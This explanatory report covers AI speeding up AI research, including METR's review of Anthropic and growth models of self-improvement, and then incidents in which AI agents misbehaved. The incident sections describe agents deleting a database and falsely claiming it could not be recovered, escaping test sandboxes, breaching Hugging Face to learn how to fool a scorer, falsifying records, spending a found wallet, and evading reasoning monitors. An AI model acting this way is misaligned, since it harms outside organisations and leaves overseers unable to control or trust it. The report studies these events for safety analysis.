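In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

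Nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the evaluators also judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The public wording was defensible as a reading of the central estimate, but it presented an estimate very close to the threshold as clearly below it.

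Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said they were necessary to avoid giving competitors a guide to going faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks and say where it stood in relation to its policy.

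In documents filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. The 10 November version treated the threshold as already met, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which credits the news site Gizmodo. Meeting the threshold does not mean that Claude can improve itself without people. Anthropic might want to look fast before selling shares, but crossing the threshold also obliges it to strengthen its security and monitoring.

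### Why a doubling may require a tenfold uplift

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, argues that a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Better models come from more training compute and from better software, meaning methods and designs that get more out of the same compute. If the growth in compute hasn't sped up, all of the acceleration has to come from better software.

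Suppose software and compute each used to supply half of the growth. Doubling the total then requires software's contribution to triple, from one half to one and a half. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty about METR's figures and uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so speeding up their work speeds up improvements by less. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, with the rate of improvement equal to the square root of their product. Making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast with the same compute would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, and Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be around 10 times after several months at the faster pace.

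She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff report a similar gain. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

The agreement between the two numbers is less impressive than it looks. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Cotra's result also depends heavily on the weight she gives labour. If labour counted for two-thirds and experiments for one-third, the range of 4 to 9 would fall to about 2.8 to 5.2.

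A true uplift of 10 would also mean that at most a tenth of a researcher's old workload still took as long as before. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI mostly assists people, who still have to read results, settle disagreements and decide what to try next. An assistant can shorten each of those jobs, so an uplift of 10 is still possible, but a smaller uplift with a smaller acceleration, say 1.5, would fit the evidence about as well.

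### When each improvement speeds up the next

A simple model from the economics of growth shows what it would take for the process to sustain itself. Let *A* stand for the level of a company's software, and *E* for its research effort. The model assumes that

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes software improve twice as fast, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The ratio *r* = λ/β compares the two.

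If AI does a share *f* of the research and the number of human researchers stays the same, total effort grows as *A*^*f*. This assumes that AI effort grows in proportion to *A*, because better software gives the company more or better AI researchers. The formula then gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ*f* − β). Growth speeds up as software improves only if λ*f* is greater than β, or equivalently if *f* × *r* is greater than 1. With *r* = 1.2, AI would have to do more than 83% of the research.

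The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which makes *r* equal to 1.2.

| Share of research that AI does | Time for each doubling of software, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| None | 41% longer |
| Half | 15% longer |
| 83% | The same |
| All | 7% shorter |

Progress past the threshold may accelerate only gradually. With these values, even a company whose AI did all the research would need ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement in software, before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took three months, all ten would take about two years, which is extremely fast but not an overnight explosion.

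The value of *r* therefore matters as much as what agents can do. Davidson's group at Forethought has used 1.2 as a central estimate, with a range from about 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, the process would slow down even with full automation, while at 3.6, growth would speed itself up if AI did only 28% of the research. Estimates of *r* come from past research, in which people did nearly all the work and compute grew at the same time, so the effects of human work and compute are hard to separate.

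Progress can also accelerate while *f* × *r* is below 1. As AI takes over more of the work, effort rises and research speeds up, as it would if the company hired more people. If AI's share then stops growing, the old slowdown returns. If the company keeps adding staff at a steady percentage each year, software growth settles at (1 − *f*)/(1 − *fr*) times its rate without AI. With *r* = 1.2 and AI doing 71% of the research, the growth rate roughly doubles permanently, without runaway growth.

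METR's result therefore doesn't show whether faster AI research feeds on itself. To find out, researchers would have to see whether progress keeps speeding up while AI's share of the work stays about the same. A year of data in which that share rose quickly cannot show this.

The model treats *r* as constant, although returns probably fall as software approaches the limits of what a chip can do. It includes no time for training, so its doublings can become arbitrarily short. It also assumes that more AI work can make up for a shortage of human work. If some human task must accompany every experiment, the stricter arithmetic of the opening example applies.

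### Chips for experiments

Compute is the most important omission. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, and the number of experiments is fixed, AI's contribution to effort counts only half as much, so the condition becomes *f* × *r* > 2. With *r* = 1.2, no amount of automation is enough. This is essentially Erdil's argument that extra researchers would run out of chips.

But software improvements also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If a company learns to train the same model with half the computation, it can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. When the number of experiments grows in proportion to *A*, the condition becomes *r* × (1 + *f*)/2 > 1. With *r* = 1.2, this holds once AI does more than two-thirds of the labour. That share is lower than in the model without chips, because better software increases the number of experiments whether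 people or AI do the labour.

So a runaway process can be impossible or fairly easy at the same value of *r*, depending on whether useful experiments get cheaper. Some do, such as tests of a faster way to carry out a calculation. Others have to be large, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one. As frontier models grow, these tests have to grow too, so the company that trains the models would save little.

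METR saw no evidence that compute, data or a lack of new ideas would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in its assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these limits. METR's finding still counts against Erdil, who expected chips to be a severe limit, but it covers only one year at one company that keeps buying more chips.

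### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that agents are less useful in real research than their test scores suggest. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that real work is far messier than the tests and that agents can manage only much shorter tasks in it. In OpenAI's data, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than predicted by METR's trend or by *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research becomes automated within a few years.

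Naam attributes the gap to how researchers build tests. They need tasks that a program can score, so they leave out much of the vague and disorganised work that people do. He estimates that the feedback from better models to faster research would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to cause an intelligence explosion. If strength means *f* × *r*, that product is now between 0.1 and 0.2. With *r* = 1.2, AI would be contributing the equivalent of 8% to 17% of the research.

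That is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times faster. The gap may arise partly because Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less detail than OpenAI. Naam and METR also measured different things. An agent that fails at long tasks can still save a researcher many hours on short ones, and METR found that most of the benefit at Anthropic came from assistance.

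Naam's data are more relevant to whether AI can take over the remaining work. In the model, if AI assistance levels off at half of the research, there is a large one-time gain and then progress slows down. To get past 83%, agents would have to handle the long, vague tasks on which OpenAI's figures show slow improvement. But four months is a short period to extrapolate from, and a single new AI model could change the trend.

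### Forecasts for 2027 and after

Several forecasts made since METR's study put full automation of AI research quite close. Michael Sellitto, who heads Anthropic's policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, said on 3 December that if nobody intervenes, models might completely train the next generation without human oversight "as early as next year", according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). He called the prospect extremely dangerous. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated the trend in Anthropic's automation index. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year.

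Todd's forecast assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones. That seems doubtful, because a company first gives agents the tasks that suit them. The index has probably risen so far mostly through work that someone could specify clearly. Choosing research directions and judging whether a result is worth a large training run may take much longer to automate.

Cotra calculates that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, within a year. But in the model above, with *r* at 1.2, even full automation would speed up progress only gradually. For her extrapolation to hold, *r* would have to be higher or experiments would have to get much cheaper, and agents would soon have to do nearly all of the research.

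Recent forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates many people in the field follow, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, because they thought diminishing returns and the dependence on compute would prevent one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, but the same scenario was much too fast on Naam's measure of real tasks.

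OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, somewhat later than Sellitto's or Todd's dates, even though the company has reason to sound ambitious. Meeting that goal depends on whether OpenAI can continue its training runs, and the planned system would still have some supervision. Naam's evidence points to a later date than any of these if agents keep improving slowly at messy work.

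Full automation of AI research in 2027 is therefore possible, but the public evidence doesn't make it the most likely outcome. Agents would have to get much better, in about a year, at the work that has been hardest for them. It is considerably more likely that agents will speed up research further by assisting people, because that only requires people to keep finding uses for better agents. METR also sees a significant risk that better models will speed up progress further.

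### A wait between generations

Anthropic has proposed slowing the feedback loop by delaying the use of each model to help train the next. Sellitto said the company had voluntarily committed to a 14-day pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a delay of 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a frontier model to build more capable ones.

A 14-day wait would lengthen a 90-day generation by about 16%, while a 90-day wait would double it. Anthropic finished its three unreleased models within about four months, so a 90-day wait would have been a serious restriction and a 14-day wait a small delay. Like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, a pause gives people more time to notice what is happening and respond, without changing how much each improvement contributes to the next.

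The pause would not stop acceleration altogether. Researchers could keep buying chips, testing their own ideas, and using the previous model, which already makes them faster. A developer and its regulator might also disagree about what counts as using a model to build another, since fixing a bug in a training program is ordinary coding work. Sellitto acknowledged that someone would have to be able to verify the pause. Without verification, a company that paused would have to trust its competitors to do the same.

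## What agents have done to real systems and in tests

Coding agents harmed real systems well before any of them could build a successor. Most of the damage has been small. Typically, an agent destroys or exposes something while doing an ordinary job for a user.

### Ordinary damage

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be recovered, although Lemkin was able to recover it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep live databases separate from the ones agents use during development.

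Deleting a database takes no unusual ability. The agent had permission to do it, and the freeze was only an instruction in its input text. Masad's fix removed that permission, which protects the data however badly the agent behaves. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false claim about recovery, that claim could have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

The problem continued with much more capable models. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, reports complaints from several developers that GPT-5.6 deleted files and whole databases without their consent. The entry is a machine-written summary, so it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

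Leaks are harder to notice than deletions. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an engineer who asked a coding assistant to check proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a file containing an access token it needed. The assistant read the entire file, which also held production passwords, and sent the contents to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. NordLayer, a security company that sells protection against such leaks, found the case. TechRadar mentions no resulting theft.

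Losses like these fall mainly on whoever gave the agent its permissions.

### An espionage campaign with Claude

People have also used agents to do harm on purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group chose the targets. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the group misled it about the purpose of the job. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for only four to six important decisions in each operation. The group got into a small number of its targets. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, closed the accounts over the following ten days and warned the victims.

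Outside security researchers questioned this account. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that would have let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. Nobody outside the company could verify the 80–90% figure, and Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, so it benefits from news of AI attacks. Some researchers also wondered why spies would get so much more out of Claude than ordinary users did.

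Anthropic's own report supports a more modest reading. Claude often exaggerated its success, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. If people really did only 10–20% of the work and Claude did the rest instantly, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations, though the time spent checking would reduce that. The 10–20% figure also doesn't show that the group broke into anything it could not have broken into without Claude.

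Even so, the campaign is a real example of a person making up for an agent's weaknesses, a possibility that METR's inability argument left out. The harm was the theft of information. A year later, Google reported that criminals and other hackers were using increasingly sophisticated AI methods, including agents, to devise and carry out attacks, according to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

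### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious known incident began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a practice program and retrieve secret data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI asked the agents to hack only these practice targets, without access to the internet or to one another. The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

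Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. The agents rarely gave up, and those that were stuck began looking for other ways to pass. They found that they could use a service OpenAI had provided for installing software to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

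Agents had already left each other notes and reached the internet during training runs in May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several such signs. On 4 July the agents' activity caused the software service to fail. The leaders who dealt with the failure did not know about the agents' messages. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and let the tests resume. By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board.

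Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board. The agents that used it divided up the work. For a while one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments, and some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task but could help the others.

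On 10 July an agent found working login details that people had left exposed on the internet, for accounts at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The next day the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds dropped their other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part in all. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it.

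The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and collected login details for internal systems. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The agents opened no customer content except five datasets that appeared connected to hacking benchmarks, and Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other models and data.

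Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended at the same time early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Others stopped searching after finding nothing they could use, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. Three days later, Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

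By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster, which triggered a security alert that led OpenAI to investigate. The next day, OpenAI linked the activity to the attack on Hugging Face. California's attorney general later alleged that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, which conflicts with OpenAI's account. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and the alert came nearly eight weeks after the agents first used the internet without authorisation.

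OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with public ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI made both comparisons with hindsight, so they may be too favourable. They still suggest that the danger was greatest inside the company, where the safeguards were weaker.

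### Why the agents attacked

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Hugging Face's investigators thought that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but METR saw far more of the agents' written reasoning. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had got the flags in the intended way, and in many cases it was impossible to get them that way.

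In fact, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. They broke into another company for information that would not have improved their scores.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. One hesitated because it had no permission to harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. METR concludes that agents joined because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and because they tended to help their peers. A few refused, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't". Some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

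At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded at least once. All the falsifications METR found were small trials. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and showed no sign of plotting against human investigators, though a method that deceives the scorer could also mislead investigators.

OpenAI attributes this behaviour to a training run that contributed to the main model. It says agents in that run increasingly cheated by probing the systems around their task, and the training reinforced this. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested the same mechanism in September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. When a scoring system doesn't detect cheating, the cheating is rewarded, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

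These agents were only trying to pass a test, and people at Hugging Face did not suspect anything more sinister. One of them, quoted in Fortune (2026), found that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But an agent doesn't need a sinister aim to do something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

METR's evidence about motives comes mostly from what the agents wrote as they worked, which may not reflect everything that influenced them. The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the removals the report points out. METR also did not study whether the agents would have done something worse if they had thought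 it would help, which matters more for the risk of catastrophe than anything else about their motives.

### Other escapes

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests, starting on 23 July. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got out of test environments that should have been isolated and reached real organisations. One model entered a live database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a fourth case that Anthropic found by September. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also found that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

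In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, all from June. It rated two of them "critical" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The details below come from Financiarul. The critical cases involved the internal system and the hospital data.

| Task | Limit crossed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A task that required a purchase | The agent used a cryptocurrency wallet that it had found online | It spent money without the owner's consent |
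| Finding public information | It entered an organisation's internal system | It changed the system, kept its access after the changes had been reversed, and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data |
| A task involving data on hospital beds | It got around a block on a government website | It downloaded records covering 24 years |
| A task without internet access | It used outside services for the forbidden operations | It kept developing the method after finishing the task |

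OpenAI discovered three of these four cases only in August or September. In the hospital case, the AI model grading the work marked some answers right and others wrong but did not consistently report the break-in. The agent that bought something had considered whether it was allowed to use the wallet. It reasoned that the details were public, the owner had probably abandoned the money, and somebody else might steal it anyway. People make similar excuses, but a company can usually question an employee about a strange purchase within three months.

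Other incidents were odd rather than harmful. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts that outside researchers found on a German wiki for software developers, which had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that agents also used Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. OpenAI found that the agents had read only public information. The research lab Transluce found a simple, failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website, apparently by OpenAI's agents.

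Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many incidents there have been. California sued the company on 16 November, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the company had made 27 of these cases public, and that the higher figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. The state lists the software library RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites among the targets. It also alleges that agents attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI told NPR that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

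One allegation concerns an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent got out of its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until people stepped in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about a day to go from getting into its servers to controlling large parts of its systems. Two hours would not have been enough for all of that, but an agent that works at machine speed and already knows what it is looking for can do a lot in that time.

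### Tests of attack and replication

The incidents show what agents do when nobody intends an attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to find out what agents could do for a determined attacker. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a skilled person about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all, which was a large change, and it did so in 3 of 10 runs. A later test reached 6 of 10. If nothing had changed between the two tests, luck alone would produce a rise at least that large almost one time in five, so the rise is only weak evidence of improvement.

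By the earlier arithmetic about compounding errors, an agent that completes 32 steps in 30% of runs gets each step right about 96.3% of the time, counting repaired mistakes as correct. For an agent that completes them in 60% of runs, the figure is 98.4%. If an attack took 100 steps of the same difficulty, the first agent would succeed about 2% of the time and the second about 20%.

The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. A well-defended company would be harder to attack. The Hugging Face breach provides some evidence about such attacks, since Hugging Face was a real company with its own security staff, and the agents still operated inside its systems for about two and a half days. But hundreds of agents shared their discoveries in that breach, so it is a poor guide to what one agent could do.

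The institute has also used a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the abilities an agent would need for rogue replication. The best models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested in 2023 completed only the easiest of their tasks. By 2025, models could rent computers and copy themselves under weak security, but they still struggled to pass identity checks or keep a copy running for long.

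An agent that scores 60% on separate tasks has much less than a 60% chance of replicating. If replication took five stages and the agent had a 60% chance of passing each, it would succeed about 8% of the time. The institute judged in 2025 that replication was unlikely to work in the real world, and had seen no model attempt it unprompted. Agents have become much better at long tasks since then, so these figures probably understate what the best agents of late 2026 can do. The identity checks may still stop them, because better programming skills don't give an agent identity documents such as a passport.

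### OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places a model at this level if it can do either of two things. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

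OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, in which a model develops attacks from known flaws, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included information about those flaws, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also used Astra to look for flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, including one that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

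This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit new flaws in some of the most carefully protected software. Whether it can do so in "many" critical systems is less clear, since OpenAI describes only the browser and the operating system in detail. When wrongly ruling out a capability could do great harm, a developer is right to apply the rule early. But breaking into a browser is several steps from shutting down a power network. Power networks use different equipment, and an attacker has to understand what that equipment controls.

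OpenAI tested these abilities without the restrictions that most users face. The public version of Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, a criminal would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. In practice, a criminal can't simply keep trying, because OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse and sets stricter limits on suspicious accounts.

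It is less certain how far Astra can be trusted to keep to its own task. OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with the hardest ExploitGym tasks and tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But the UK AI Security Institute reported a very different result on 28 September, described in The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. With OpenAI's misuse detection switched off, Astra carried out an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

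OpenAI counted attempts and the institute counted completed attacks, so part of the difference may be that Astra is better at completing the attacks it attempts. That cannot be the full explanation, because a model that never attempted such attacks would complete none. Astra's good behaviour in OpenAI's test evidently doesn't carry over to every situation. It may also have recognised the tempting targets as a trap.

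OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks inside OpenAI, it also raised about half as many serious alarms as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra probably behaved better, but the drop in alarms is harder to interpret because Astra is also harder to monitor.

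### From these losses to a catastrophe

The known losses are deleted databases, stolen information, some misspent money, and a great deal of work for security staff. None of the incidents described here is known to have killed anyone. In 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, a piece of malicious software, without the help of AI agents. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, which is at the lower end of what might count as a catastrophe. If the Hugging Face breach had cost $10 million to investigate and repair, that would be less than a thousandth of NotPetya's damage.

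Lack of skill is no longer the main reason agents have not caused a catastrophe. The agents broke into a company that had people to defend it, using flaws that nobody knew about. They did little damage partly because they were looking for information about a test and had no reason to disrupt anything. They might have done far more if they had thought the information was on a hospital's servers and that shutting those down would help them get it. Lemkin's agent destroyed his data even though it had no reason to.

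Size and endurance are a larger obstacle. Dario Amodei wrote in September that, within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). The July agents were far from this. They got in each other's way, sometimes ignored requests to stop, and never found a general way to fool the scorer, which was their actual aim. They also depended on models that OpenAI ran, so the company could stop them by ending the test once it knew what they were doing.

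A lasting network of that kind would face the same obstacles as any other form of rogue replication. Hijacked home computers would be little use for running a frontier model, though they could still carry out attacks planned by a model running elsewhere. Amodei's forecast therefore seems too early for agents acting alone, unless replication turns out to be much easier than it appeared in the 2025 tests. The forecast is more plausible for agents run by a government or criminal group that already has the chips and wants to do damage, because those agents would only have to be good at the attack.

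One of the people who investigated the Hugging Face breach wrote in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. Whether it is the last one depends on whether later agents make their mistakes as openly as these did. In July the agents wrote nearly all their plans on a message board that investigators could later read, and OpenAI still took weeks to notice.

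## What extinction would require

The attack Amodei described in September would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and nearly everyone would probably survive it. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a proposed threshold for a global catastrophe of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Amodei's attack would cause less than $10 trillion in damage, and a disaster that killed 10 million people would leave about 99.9% of humanity alive.

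According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a disaster would cause human extinction only if it killed virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and left any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time.

A cyberattack is very unlikely to cause human extinction by itself. If agents shut down the power grids of many countries for months, water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries would fail, and millions of people might die. But farmers who use little machinery would still grow food, and engineers would disconnect the affected equipment and restart what they could. The agents would also lose many of the computers they run on.

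Even much deadlier disasters leave survivors. The 1918 influenza killed 1–5% of the world's population. Diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, but descendants of the survivors still live there. One group of researchers estimates that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, largely through famine, while another group expects less smoke and a milder outcome. Even under the higher estimate, about 3 billion people would survive.

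### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains its method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. He, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

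The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists the ways the RAND team thought AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, or AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or take control of the weapons without authorisation. But the team concluded that even firing all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors. People live in too many places, there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

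The team found engineered pathogens harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave only 4,000, a disaster would have to kill about 99.99995%. The 800,000 survivors would be scattered, with about one in a town of 10,000, and would have to find each other. But remote communities would probably cut themselves off when they heard the news and survive in groups. The team thought a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, so these isolated groups would be the main obstacle to extinction.

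In the climate scenario, an AI arranges for factories to make gases that warm the planet far more per tonne than carbon dioxide does. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND's researchers called this a true extinction threat, though they found it unclear what AI would contribute.

The hypothesis therefore held only in part. The researchers could neither establish that the threat from pathogens was likely nor rule it out. They also warned that disasters could combine. A slightly less lethal disease could still cause extinction if nuclear strikes hit the survivors, and a small remaining population might die out in the next natural disaster.

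The team also chose a hypothesis that is hard to refute. A scenario with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone would be a terrible risk, but it would not be "conclusive". The study's account of the obstacles is more useful than its overall verdict.

### What an AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it had all four of the following: the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions from them, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

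A user can give an agent the goal of destroying humanity in a sentence, as ChaosGPT's user did. Few people want to kill everyone, but some have wanted something close to it. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to wipe out everyone except its own members, tried to make an anthrax weapon, and carried out attacks with nerve agents.

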